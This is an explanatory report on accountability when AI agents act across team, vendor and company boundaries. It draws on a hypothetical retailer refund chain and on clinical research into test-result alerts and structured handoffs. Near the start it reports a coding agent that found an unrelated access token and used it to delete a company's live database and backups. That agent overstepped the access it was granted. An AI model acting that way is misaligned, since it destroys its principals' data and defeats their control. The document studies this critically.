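# Who owns an AI agent's action when it crosses team and system boundaries

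## Ownership, boundaries and responsibility gaps

An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans, acts through tools, observes the result and continues. Companies use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers. Agents often act outside the department that runs them, in another team's systems, on the platform of a vendor (a company that supplies the model, the agent, or a tool the agent uses), or in another firm. A boundary is any point where an action passes from the control of one team, system or organisation to that of another. When an action goes wrong after crossing a boundary, people disagree about who owned it. *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports on a Wharton study in which managers said it was unclear who should take responsibility when an AI system fails.

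When ordinary software crosses a boundary, as a payroll program does when it sends monthly instructions to a bank, a programmer has chosen that crossing in advance. An agent chooses its crossings as it works. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, defines an agent by its loop of planning, acting and observing. A script makes only the calls its author wrote into it, so an access key that permits more than the script needs does no harm. An agent picks each step after seeing the result of the last, and it may well use the extra access.

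### What "owning" an action can mean

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings and payments. The founder describes the incident in Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, made by Cursor and running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, which is set aside for testing. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups seemed to be lost too.

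Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The request carried a valid token, so Railway's API executed it, as it would have for a deployment script. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but API requests took effect immediately. For years this had mattered little, because the scripts using the API did only what engineers had written. Abdelwahab adds that a person who types a command knows why, whereas an agent acts on its interpretation of a task, which can drift.

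"Owning" the deletion can mean several things that the literature on accountability distinguishes, as the survey *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) makes clear. Answering for an action means having to explain it to the people it affected and take their questions. Control means being able to stop it. Repair means correcting the error, compensating people for it and preventing it from recurring. Legal liability means facing the consequences that the law attaches to the action.

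At PocketOS, the four kinds of ownership were split between companies. Crane answered to the customers, spending the Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their own customers stood at the counter. He had no realistic chance of stopping a nine-second deletion. Cursor had a better one, since its software ran the agent and, by Crane's account, its documentation described guardrails that could halt destructive actions. Railway could also have stopped it by applying the 48-hour delay it gave its website users. Repair fell to Railway, which recovered the database from separate off-site disaster backups and then extended the 48-hour delay to its API. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, confirms that the data was recovered. Liability was still unsettled when Crane wrote. He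 had contacted lawyers, blamed Cursor and Railway, and put off the question of what Anthropic might owe as the maker of the model. If a court held Anthropic liable, each of the four kinds of ownership would have fallen to a different company.

The two accounts disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with narrower permissions, which matters for ownership. Crane writes that every Railway token carried full permissions and that PocketOS had no warning of this. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. In both accounts, PocketOS held a token without understanding how much access it gave.

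Afterwards Crane asked the agent why it had done it, and it produced a list of the safety rules it had broken. He calls this a confession, though it is a weak one. Cranefield and Oren use a scheme from the public administration literature in which holding someone to account has three phases: the person gives an account, others question it, and they pass judgment, with sanctions if needed. An agent can generate text for the first two phases, but the third has no effect on an agent because, as Reid and colleagues point out, dismissal and liability do not deter it.

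So the owner has to be a person. Managers already assign accountability with the RACI matrix, which lists who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each activity. Several people may share the work, but only one is accountable, and that person has the authority to say yes or no. The accountable owner of an agent's action is likewise a named person who answers for it and has the authority to stop it and have it corrected. That person holds three of the four kinds of ownership, while law and contract still determine the fourth, liability.

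### One wrong refund

PocketOS had one agent. The problem gets harder when agents pass work to each other, and an invented example shows how.

A retailer's customer service department runs a refund agent on a vendor's platform. The refund agent handles 1,000 requests a day. The retailer is both the deployer (the organisation that puts the agent to work) and the principal (the party it acts for). The refund agent asks the finance department's payment agent to pay the customer and a courier company's agent to collect the goods.

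A customer asks for a refund on a £400 camera. The retailer's rule is to pay only after the courier has collected the goods. The refund agent finds the order, approves the claim and sends the payment agent a message: "Refund £400 on this order. Customer reports a faulty lens. Collection booked." The message leaves out the rule about waiting. The payment agent checks that the order exists, that the amount matches the price and that the request comes from the retailer's own refund agent, then pays. Two days later the courier's driver finds nobody at home and records a failed collection in a system that no one at the retailer reads. Five weeks later an accountant notices that the retailer paid the refund but never got the camera back.

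The head of customer service can say that her agent only made a request and that finance released the money. Finance can say that the request came from an authorised source and passed every check, and that customer service is responsible for the terms of a refund. The platform vendor delivered the message as the retailer had configured it. The courier reported the failed collection as its contract required and had no say over the payment. The customer may also have done nothing wrong, since she was at work on Thursday and assumes the retailer let her keep the item.

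Each of these defences is true, and there will be more cases like the camera. If one request in 200 goes wrong in this way, the retailer makes five wrong refunds a day, or about 1,800 a year. Checking every request by hand is impractical, since at three minutes each, one day's requests would take 50 hours.

The example is slightly ahead of common practice. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and had not yet seen any deliberately connect different agents across several business functions through explicit protocols, though they list a ServiceNow product that coordinates specialised agents across departments.

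### Responsibility gaps and many hands

The term "responsibility gap" dates from Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Control requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose otherwise. An ordinary machine's operating manual sets out what the machine will do, so control and responsibility pass from the manufacturer to the operator. This arrangement fails when a machine learns in use. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings to suit the traffic in the building. A responsibility gap arises when nobody has enough control over a machine's action to take responsibility for it.

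Matthias also considers having a human expert check what the machine produces, but dismisses this remedy because anyone who could supply an expert for every machine would not need the machines. The retailer's 50 hours of daily review are an example of the same problem.

The refund fits only partly. Nobody could have predicted that exact message about that camera, but whoever designed the link between the two agents could have made "goods collected?" a compulsory field. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue more generally that what looks like a machine's decision results from permissions, training and deployment that people chose, and that calling the system "autonomous" draws attention away from those choices. They still see a real problem, because causes spread across many actors, agents act faster than people can intervene, and the law was written with human decisions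 in mind.

The problem of many hands, an older idea, fits the refund better. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, describes it in governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson would examine each person's excuse rather than blame whoever is at the top or everyone collectively. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) examines the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If that excuse clears one person, it clears all the others too, and nobody is responsible. Ignorance is not a much better excuse. The head of customer service could not have foreseen this refund, but with 1,000 requests a day she should have expected some to lose a condition on the way.

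Thompson also recommends describing the harm narrowly. For example, saying "the payment request omitted the condition" rather than "the retailer lost £400" helps identify the people responsible, who in this case designed the request. This does not always work, because the harm in large disasters can exceed the sum of the individual mistakes, so Thompson wants organisations to name overseers in advance.

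Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only one of at least four gaps, and that systems that don't learn can have them too. A culpability gap opens when everyone involved has a legitimate excuse, so nobody deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, people can no longer explain to each other why they, or the system they belong to, acted as they did; the clerk on the phone cannot tell the customer why her claim went through. The public accountability gap concerns officials, who owe explanations to a public forum. The retailer has no such duty, but a welfare office with the same chain of agents would. An active responsibility gap exists when people who design, run or use a system do not see that preventing future harm is their job, or lack the skill or motivation to do it.

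In the refund case, the culpability gap is probably smaller than it seems from all the defences offered, because somebody designed that message. The active responsibility gap is wide, because nobody in finance thought it was their job to ask what conditions customer service had set, and nobody at all was reading the courier's reports.

Some philosophers think the worry about responsibility gaps is overdone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Simpson and Müller's argument that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took proper care, and that society accepts this as long as the risks are as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are tolerable, but they reply that nobody has yet settled what proper care means for AI, so the argument assumes what it needs to show. Simpson and Müller seem right about a single £400 refund, which the retailer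 can write off, but doing so does nothing about the other four refunds that day.

For practical purposes, a responsibility gap exists when harm has happened and no one can fairly or practically be held answerable for it. The concept is in dispute, and *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls it defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower concepts.

### Three tiers of governance

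How a gap can be addressed depends on who has authority on each side of the boundary. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers, according to the least shared governance that binds any two agents in an interaction.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can impose any controls it chooses. Under federated governance, several organisations run their own agents but accept shared rules, which they agree among themselves or take from a mediating party. In open environments, there is no common authority, the parties distrust each other by default, and each has to contain and verify every interaction.

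One refund can involve all three tiers. The refund agent and the payment agent come under singular governance, even with a vendor's platform involved, because Reid and colleagues treat an agent that a vendor runs for an organisation as one that the two deploy jointly. The courier's agent belongs to another company. The link to it is federated if a contract binds both companies to common rules for their agents, and open if the agents merely exchange messages over the internet. The customer may also send her own agent to argue for the refund, and neither company governs that agent. Reid and colleagues warn that a company which assumes its customer is human can place its system in the wrong tier.

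The tiers describe how far an organisation's authority reaches, but not who inside the organisation should use it. The retailer had full authority to withhold that £400, but each of its two departments assumed the other was handling it.

A handoff is the passing of work, with the information and responsibility that belong to it, from one person or agent to another. Hospitals do this at every change of shift, and a test result can arrive after the doctor who ordered it has gone home. As with the camera, a competent receiver may act on an incomplete message and lose track of a condition that is still open. Clinicians have studied for decades how this happens and what prevents it. Reid and colleagues think organisations can extend some human practices to agents, such as separating duties and keeping audit trails, but they also list differences: agents act faster than people can step in, copies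 of one agent all repeat the same flaw, and an agent's identity may be short-lived. By contrast, a night nurse puzzled by a note can ring the doctor who wrote it, and both will still be answerable next week. The clinical comparison is therefore likely to help most with what a handoff should contain and who confirms receiving it, and least with speed and deterrence.

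## How responsibility is lost at clinical handoffs

When a radiologist sees a shadow on a lung, treating the patient falls to whoever ordered the scan, often a doctor the radiologist has never met. In a hospital with electronic records, the radiologist makes this handoff by flagging the result in a message, which software delivers, and a log records whether anyone opened it. AI agents pass work to each other in much the same way, so these messages are probably a better guide to the retailer's problem than a conversation between two nurses at the end of a shift.

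### Alerts that somebody opened

Singh, Thomas and colleagues (2009), in *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting*, tracked such messages at the outpatient clinics of a veterans' hospital in Houston. They expected electronic delivery to eliminate missed results. Between November 2007 and June 2008 the clinics did 123,638 imaging tests, and radiologists flagged 1,196 of them, just under 1%, as critically abnormal. Each flag put an alert in a window that clinicians saw when they logged in. The alert disappeared once somebody opened it, or after two weeks if nobody did.

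The researchers allowed four weeks for a response. A reviewer who did not know which alerts had been opened searched each patient's record for follow-up, such as a call to the patient, a further test or a referral. If the record showed none, the researchers phoned the clinician in case they had acted without writing it down. Nobody had opened 217 of the alerts (18.1%), and 92 alerts (7.7%) had no timely follow-up.

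Clinicians had opened 71 of the 92 alerts that lacked follow-up. Follow-up was missing for 7.3% of the opened alerts and 9.7% of the 217 unopened ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A doctor could see a result without opening the alert, by coming across the radiologist's report in the patient's record, or a colleague could deal with it. Opening an alert did not commit anyone to following up. It also cleared the alert from the screen, so a doctor who meant to come back to the result later lost the reminder. Many of these clinicians may have needed little more than a prompt, since a week after the researchers' phone calls they had taken the right action in half of the 92 cases. About two thirds of the missed results had raised a suspicion of new cancer, and within nine months doctors had diagnosed cancer in 11 of the 92 patients.

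The hospital had no comparable figures from its paper days, so the study cannot show whether alerts work better than paper, though Singh and colleagues think they probably do. They still wanted alerts to stay on the screen until the clinician signed a statement of what he or she had done, and they wanted the software to track that response rather than the click. They were asking for acceptance, which is the receiver's explicit confirmation that it has taken over the work, and then for evidence that the work was done. The Houston system recorded neither. The retailer's payment agent would likewise have logged the refund request as received, but that entry would not have shown that the agent had taken on the refund or completed it.

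### Two recipients

As a safeguard, the Houston software sent a second copy of the alert to the patient's regular primary care doctor when a trainee, a specialist or a stand-in ordered the test. About half of the alerts went to two people, and these were handled worse than alerts that went to one.

| | One recipient | Two recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 589 | 607 |
| Nobody opened the alert | 71 (12.0%) | 146 (24.0%) |
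| No timely follow-up | 39 (6.6%) | 53 (8.7%) |

The counting rules favoured the pairs, since an alert counted as opened if either clinician opened it and as followed up if either acted. Even so, the pairs missed 53 of 607 results. If each member had independently missed 6.6% of results, both would have missed the same one only about 0.4% of the time, or in two or three cases.

After adjusting for the type of test, the kind of clinician who ordered it and several other factors, Singh and colleagues found that the odds of no follow-up were about twice as high with two recipients as with one (odds ratio 1.99, where 1 means no difference). The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.06, almost no effect, to about 3.5. The unadjusted difference between 6.6% and 8.7% could be due to chance.

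They argue that a second recipient makes it unclear who is responsible, because the primary care doctor assumes that whoever ordered the test will deal with it, and the other clinician assumes the primary care doctor will. They had not planned to interview anyone, but seven of the clinicians they phoned volunteered that the follow-up was someone else's job.

Divided care, rather than the second alert, may have caused the problem. Second alerts went out only when someone other than the regular doctor had ordered the test, so these patients' care was already split between people. Trainees, for example, worked in the clinics for only half a day to a day every two weeks. The analysis adjusted for trainees as a group, but it could not remove every difference between patients with one doctor and patients with several. The second alert may have made no difference, or even helped a little. Only an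 experiment that added second recipients at random could settle this. Still, half of the alerts had a backup recipient, and that did not ensure the results were handled safely.

For *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting*, Hysong, Sawhney and colleagues (2011) ran six focus groups with 44 staff at two large veterans' facilities. One primary care doctor complained of getting alerts that belonged to a surgeon, and said that "everybody expects us to be the backup". A doctor who thinks they were sent the second copy of an alert as a backup is unlikely to take responsibility for it.

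US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals carry out root-cause analyses, which trace an adverse event or near miss back to the conditions that allowed it. Powell, Sittig and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, reviewed 214 of these analyses from 2013 to 2018 and found 88 in which software played some part in a late diagnosis. The median delay, where they could determine it, was six months. Eleven of the 88 involved unclear responsibility for follow-up. In one, a primary care doctor and a specialist both received a patient's biopsy results and neither took appropriate action. In another, a dermatologist consulting electronically advised that the patient should come to the dermatology clinic, but neither the dermatologist nor the primary care doctor placed the order, because practice varied locally and nobody was sure whose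 job it was. These analyses show how responsibility is lost, but they can't show how often, because hospitals investigate only the cases that went wrong or nearly did.

The same ambiguity exists outside American veterans' hospitals. *Closing the loop on test results to reduce communication failures* (Wright, Lennox and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with five practitioners, including the directors of an emergency department and an imaging department. The interviewees described no consistent rule on whether the ordering clinician, the radiologist or the patient's primary care doctor must follow up a test, or on when that duty ends.

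In Houston, follow-up was missing in 3 of 206 cases when a radiologist phoned a clinician as well as sending the alert, against 84 of 745 when the alert went out alone (adjusted odds ratio 0.12). Both figures leave out patients who were soon admitted to hospital. The call itself may not explain all of the difference, because hospital rules required calls only for life-threatening or emergency findings, and doctors act quickly on those however the news arrives. But unlike an alert, a call has to be answered by a particular person, and the caller knows who that was. Calls also take time, and one practitioner whom Wright and colleagues interviewed estimated that phoning through every abnormal radiology result could mean a call for up to 80% of tests.

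After the camera refund, the retailer might consider using the same safeguard by sending the courier's failed-collection reports to both customer service and finance. Each department could then assume that the other was following up with the customer.

### Nobody at the other end

The same Houston hospital had a worse problem with bowel-cancer screening. The test checks a stool sample for hidden blood, and a positive result usually calls for a colonoscopy. Hospital rules required an alert to the patient's clinician for every positive result, yet 40% of eligible cases had no recorded response after two weeks. Singh, Wilson and colleagues (2009) investigated why in *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records*.

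The cause was a series of reasonable decisions combined with one wrong software setting. Patients took the test cards home and many never returned them, so the laboratory entered an order only when it received a card. Technicians could not easily tell who had requested the test unless a doctor's name was on the card, but the software required an ordering clinician. The laboratory therefore entered one of its own staff as the ordering clinician, relying on the software to copy any high-priority alert to the patient's primary care doctor. The software did not do this for these orders because someone had set the list of default recipients incorrectly. The researchers never found out when or how this happened.

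So the alert went to a laboratory employee, who did not know that no one else had received it. This happened to more than a third of the positive results. Before the hospital corrected the setting on 28 November 2008, 29.9% of the misdirected alerts had no follow-up within 30 days, compared with 4.5% of the rest. After the correction, the 29.9% fell to 5.4% and stayed low for the four months the researchers kept monitoring. No patients in the study were harmed, though the researchers had been phoning clinicians about missed results during the study.

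This is stronger evidence than the two-recipient finding because the researchers knew the mechanism and changed only one thing. The rate dropped immediately in the affected group and stayed about the same in the other. This is also the clinical case most like an agent deployment. Every component worked as its operators believed it should, and the log recorded the message as delivered, but the recipient was a placeholder someone had entered to fill a required field. If a retailer requires an "owner" field in every agent's messages, many of those fields will probably contain the name of whoever configured the agent.

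Handoffs also fail when the recipient is away or has left. In 18 of the 88 cases that Powell and colleagues examined, a clinician was away and nobody was properly covering the inbox. One hospital sent biopsy results to a clinician on maternity leave. Another sent imaging results to a trainee who had finished the rotation and left. Both messages arrived at valid addresses. Absent nurses, clerks and coordinators also caused delays, which is easy to forget when a policy names only doctors.

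In 15 more cases, the software never produced a notification. One clinician had set it to show only abnormal results. That would have been reasonable, but the laboratory system had no cut-off value for one test and so never marked that test's results as abnormal. When one of those results was abnormal, the clinician missed it.

### Too many messages

That clinician had a reason for filtering. Doctors in Hysong and colleagues' focus groups said the number of alerts was their biggest obstacle. One estimated 60 to 70 a day, at two or three minutes each, which adds up to between two and three and a half hours of unscheduled work. Another counted 150 on a fairly ordinary day. Many of the messages needed no decision, such as running updates on whether another department had arranged a patient's transport.

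Overload appears in 20 of the 88 root-cause analyses. Powell and colleagues describe a clinician who missed test results while receiving more than 100 notifications a day. Another clinician, who was covering for an absent colleague, received more than 200 in one day and missed an abnormal result. Unlike the hospital in the maternity-leave case, this second hospital had named a substitute, but the substitute had two people's messages to read.

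Unlike in the other failures, ownership here is clear. The doctor knows the result is hers, but she has no time to get to it, or she clears it in a batch with the normal ones, as happened with one positive stool test. Companies that ask a person to approve AI agents' actions have the same problem when there are more actions than the person has time to review.

Better tracking helps only if somebody has time to act on it. The veterans' software had no way to follow a result after its alert had gone, so doctors improvised, and some left their own notes unsigned so that the system would keep reminding them. But in five of the cases, the clinical team had a list, from a hospital system, of high-risk patients whose results needed follow-up, and the diagnoses were still late.

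The remedies also work against each other. Copying a second person on a message makes it less likely to reach nobody, but it adds to that person's inbox. The doctor who resented being the backup guessed that the workload in primary care would fall by half if each department dealt with its own alerts.

### Does a change of hands do harm in itself?

Each of these failures is a flaw in how people handed over the work. But something may also be lost whenever work changes hands, however well people do it. If so, an organisation should use fewer handoffs, and a chain of five agents would be worse than one agent, no matter how good the messages between them were.

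One anaesthetist sometimes takes over from another in the middle of an operation. The best-known study of these handovers, published in 2018 by researchers in Ontario, covered 313,066 adults who had major surgery. In 5,941 cases (1.9%), the handover was complete, meaning that the first anaesthetist did not come back. Within 30 days, 44% of these patients had died, returned to hospital or suffered a major complication, compared with 29% of the others.

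Much of that gap has nothing to do with handovers. *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications* points to the main difficulty, which is that long operations are more likely both to include a handover and to end badly. In Ontario, operations with a handover lasted 321 minutes on average, and those without lasted 199. Weighting the Ontario figures for length, urgency, the patient's other illnesses and other factors cut the gap from 14 percentage points to 6.8. That would still mean one extra bad outcome for every 15 handovers. A later study of 102,156 heart operations in the province, *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality*, also found more deaths after handovers, both at 30 days and at one year.

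Weighting can only adjust for what the records contain. An operation that is going badly in ways no billing code captures may run late and so outlast the anaesthetist's shift. *Effect of intraoperative handovers of anesthesia care on mortality* (Meersch, Weiss and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by assigning handovers at random. The trial, known as HandiCAP, included 1,817 patients at 12 German centres. All were seriously ill and were having major surgery expected to last at least two hours. Within 30 days, 30% of the handover group and 33% of the group that kept one anaesthetist had died, been readmitted or had a serious complication. The difference favoured handovers but was not significant (odds ratio 0.89, confidence interval 0.72 to 1.10).

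The German trial's null result is informative because its confidence interval excludes the Ontario estimate of 6.8 percentage points more bad outcomes with a handover. The interval runs from 6.8 points fewer to 1.9 points more. Either the Ontario estimate still contains a good deal of confounding, or handovers were safer in the German trial than in Ontario.

The anaesthesia handovers in the HandiCAP trial may well have been safer than most. According to a Rethinking Clinical Trials summary of a talk by Melanie Meersch-Dini, the trial's lead investigator, German hospitals have an anaesthetist in the operating room and a more senior one who supervises three or four rooms. Someone who knew the case may therefore have remained responsible while the person in the room changed. The trial also excluded nights and weekends, when staff are tired and there are fewer of them. None of the centres used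 a standard handover protocol, but the investigators told staff what information to pass on and let them decide how. HandiCAP is therefore good evidence that a daytime handover with known contents does little harm, but much weaker evidence about a hurried handover at night.

The newest review, *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?* (Zou, Chen and Zhang, 2026), leans the other way. It pooled 14 studies with just over a million patients and reported a 44% higher risk of death or complications with a handover. Its search up to June 2025 found only one randomised trial, HandiCAP, and Zou and colleagues accept that they cannot establish causation. The 44% is also hard to reconcile with the review's own table. Eight studies went into that figure, and for six of them the table gives main odds ratios between 0.89 and 1.12 (11% lower odds to 12% higher). It is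 hard to see how the average reached 1.44 unless the calculation used some raw figures in place of adjusted ones. The results also differ far more than chance would explain, so a single average would mean little even if it were correct.

A later trial in Houston compares usual handovers with ones in which the anaesthetist follows a semi-structured aid in the electronic record. According to the registry entry that Syfrah (2024) reproduces, the researchers aim to enrol 4,500 patients on two operating floors, and every four weeks they randomly choose which floor uses the aid. They planned to finish collecting their main outcomes at the end of April 2026, and the entry shows no results. Every patient in the trial has a handover, so it does not test whether to hand over at all.

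The randomised evidence gives little support to the idea that handoffs are harmful in themselves, so a low number of handoffs is a poor target on its own. The comparison with AI agents is imperfect, though. A fresh anaesthetist relieves a tired one, which may offset any information lost between them, but agents do not tire. A handoff between agents therefore needs some other benefit, such as separate permissions or specialised skill, to justify the risk.

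### Four failures to tell apart

Structured programmes such as I-PASS mostly improve what one clinician tells another. They don't help when the message goes to a laboratory employee, or to two doctors who each leave it to the other. Responsibility has been lost at clinical handoffs in at least four ways, and any of them could happen at the retailer.

- No recipient. The message goes to nobody, to someone who has left, or to a placeholder who cannot act on it. The courier's unread report of the failed collection is an example.
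- Two recipients. Both could act, and each has grounds for thinking that the other will. This is what the retailer risks if it sends the courier's reports to both departments and stops there.
- Received but not accepted. Someone opens the message, or an agent processes it, without confirming who now has the work. The payment agent took in the refund request, and nobody in finance took on the question of whether the camera had come back.
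- Accepted but overloaded. One named person agrees that the job is hers and cannot do it at the volume that arrives. An employee whom the retailer told to check all 1,000 refund requests a day would be in this position by mid-morning.

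## What structured clinical handoffs have achieved

Hospitals have mostly tried to make handoffs safer by deciding in advance what the sender must tell the receiver, usually with a mnemonic to help staff remember it. *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions* (McCarthy, Motala and colleagues, 2025) searched for evidence on 12 of these schemes and found more than one study for only two. One is SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation), which researchers have tested mainly on nurses. The other is I-PASS, which has stronger evidence, all of it about doctors.

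### The five parts of I-PASS

Suppose a day doctor on a children's ward is handing over a seven-year-old girl with a kidney infection to the night doctor. She is on gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if it builds up in the blood, so the ward has sent a blood sample to check the level before her next dose. Under I-PASS, the handoff might go like this.

| Part | In this handoff |
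|---|---|
| Illness severity | She is a "watcher", meaning that she is not unstable but could get worse. |
| Patient summary | Seven years old, kidney infection, second day of gentamicin, temperature coming down. |
| Action list | Look up the gentamicin level at eleven. The next dose is due at midnight. |
| Situation awareness and contingency planning | Her kidneys have been slow to clear the drug. If the level is high, hold the dose and ring the kidney specialist. |
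| Synthesis by receiver | The night doctor repeats the plan in his own words. |

The night doctor says that he will look up the level at eleven and give the dose at midnight. The day doctor corrects him, saying that he should give it only if the level is low enough. The night doctor repeats the plan with the condition included. This last step is a read-back, in which the receiver restates the message so that the sender can correct it. The night doctor left out the condition at first, even though his colleague had just told him about it. The condition on the gentamicin is much like the retailer's rule against paying before the courier has the camera.

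The mnemonic came with a lot of training. Residents, the junior doctors who look after patients from day to day, attended a two-hour workshop, partly on teamwork, and a one-hour role-play session. They also had a computer module to work through alone. Senior doctors learned to observe handoffs and give feedback using standard forms. Each hospital also ran a campaign to make the new routine part of its culture. The main studies tested this whole program, so a hospital that only prints the mnemonic's five parts on a pocket card has adopted a small part of what was tested.

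### Nine hospitals, then 32

The developers of I-PASS first ran a pilot with an earlier mnemonic on two wards of Boston Children's Hospital, where medical errors fell from 33.8 to 18.3 per 100 admissions. Their larger study, *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), covered 10,740 admissions of children at nine hospitals. The researchers looked for errors themselves instead of waiting for staff to report them. A medical error here is any failure in the process of care, whether or not it harms anyone, and an adverse event is harm that results from care.

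| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable adverse events per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Non-preventable adverse events per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Minutes of spoken handoff per patient | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events by 30%, or about one fewer preventable event for every 70 admissions. Both changes were far larger than chance would explain. The handoffs improved on all 14 elements the researchers had chosen to check, nine written and five spoken. The handoffs took no longer than before, and residents spent as much time with patients and families, so the programme's extra work was in the training.

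Non-preventable events hardly changed. They would probably have fallen too if healthier patients or laxer counting had produced the improvement. But errors fell significantly at only six of the nine sites, and they rose at one of the other three. McCarthy and colleagues also point out that the rates of falls, medication errors, procedure-related errors and hospital infections did not change, so the whole gain came from other kinds of error.

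Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, took the programme to 32 hospitals, 12 of them community hospitals, and to adult wards as well as children's. Outside coaches worked with each hospital for 18 months. The share of spoken handoffs with all five parts rose from 20% to 66%, and the share of written ones from 10% to 74%. The share of observed handoffs with good read-backs rose from 31% to 83%. Harm from bad handoffs fell by 47%, with major events falling from 1.7 to 0.9 per resident per year and minor ones from 17.5 to 9.3.

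That 47% is weaker evidence than the 30% from the nine hospitals because it rests on residents' reports. *Mentored Implementation of I-PASS for Better Handoffs and Safer Care*, the project's final report by Landrigan, Starmer and colleagues, describes how the researchers asked residents who had worked on the ward each month to estimate how many patients had been harmed because of a problematic handoff. Of those asked, 58.6% replied. Nobody checked the estimates against patients' records, so the change in actual harm may differ from the change in reported harm. The hospitals had just trained these residents in a method meant to prevent such harm, and residents who think handoffs have improved may be slower to blame one. Training could also have the opposite effect by teaching residents to notice bad handoffs.

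The final report also includes a follow-up from a year later. About nine in ten hospitals still used I-PASS as the standard structure for spoken handoffs, according to the doctors who had led the project there. Only about half still had anyone regularly observing handoffs.

### What a before-and-after study can't show

Both studies compared hospitals with their own past, so any fall in errors after a hospital introduced I-PASS may be due to the programme or to something else that changed in the same months, such as new prescribing software or more nurses. A hospital that signs up for one safety programme is quite likely to be running others. The programme also included observation, and people behave differently when they know somebody is watching. More than 80 hospitals applied for the 32 places in the second study, so those that took part were already keen. Each hospital introduced everything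 at once, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the mnemonic from that of the workshops or the feedback.

Randomly assigning the programme addresses most of these problems, but not the last. Tam, Nijjar and colleagues (2018), in *Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward*, criticise the nine-hospital study on these grounds and report their own randomised trial. In early 2013, they randomly assigned nine of 18 ward teams at Vancouver General Hospital to use a structured handoff, while the other nine carried on as before.

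The Vancouver programme was much lighter than I-PASS. Residents got a pocket card and a single 45-minute training session that ended with 10 to 15 minutes of supervised practice. They learned a different mnemonic, SIGNOUT?, which covers similar information but ends by inviting questions, whereas I-PASS requires a read-back. They also got a quiet place and a fixed half hour for handing over, and criteria for choosing which patients to mention, because one senior resident covered more than 100 patients overnight and could not hear about them all.

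The trained teams handed over 34% more patients (62.9 per 1,000 patient-nights, against 46.9). The night doctors also ordered tests or treatment more often for those teams' patients (111 times, against 78), perhaps because the day teams had left more instructions. Errors did not fall. The researchers found them in 12 of 250 patients handed over by the trained teams (4.8%) and in 8 of 196 from the other teams (4.1%).

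Twenty errors are too few to show whether the programme changed the error rate. The confidence interval for the relative risk runs from 0.49 to 2.82, so the programme could have halved the rate or nearly tripled it. A 23% fall, as in the nine-hospital study, is well within that range. A trial would need roughly 6,000 handed-over patients in each group to detect a fall of that size from a rate of 4.1%.

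The trial also counted errors only among patients who were handed over. If an untrained team failed to mention a sick patient and the night doctor then missed something, the comparison left out that error, even though a better handoff should prevent errors of that kind. The trained teams followed the programme only in part, since fewer than half of their handoffs were face to face. The Vancouver trial shows that a short training session can get doctors to hand over more patients, but the effect on errors remains about as uncertain as before.

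McCarthy and colleagues found two randomised trials of I-PASS itself, and neither showed a statistically significant effect on patient outcomes. Many of the outcomes in those trials, such as length of stay, depend on so many other things that a better handoff might not change them. In a third trial, at intensive care wards in Germany, doctors used a tablet checklist that included a read-back. Over 1,038 admissions, the checklist made no significant difference to deaths, length of stay or readmissions to intensive care, but the doctors had received only brief instructions for using the tablets.

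### How much handoff is enough

*Patient Hand-Off Initiation and Evaluation (PHONE) Study* (Clanton et al., 2017) reports a randomised trial that assigned surgical patients at a large teaching hospital to services using either a long, rigorous formal handoff or a short one focused on essentials. Residents received training in handoff techniques, and researchers observed them at work. The trial covered 5,157 admissions and was more than four times the size of the Vancouver trial.

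*Physician inpatient handoffs* (Allen-Dicker, Kerwin and colleagues, 2024) reports that a formal handoff took 20.6 minutes and a focused one 6.7. Per 100 admissions, there were 3.8 deaths and 15.9 adverse events with the formal handoff, and 4.3 deaths and 17.5 adverse events with the focused one. Neither the difference in deaths nor the difference in adverse events was statistically significant. Patients in the formal group went home slightly sooner, after 5.5 days instead of 5.9, and that difference was significant.

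People sometimes use this trial to argue for keeping handoffs short, and tripling the time brought no obvious gain in safety. But all three figures were better with the longer version, so it may have had a small benefit that even 5,000 admissions could not confirm. The trial does not settle whether such a benefit would justify 14 minutes of a surgeon's evening.

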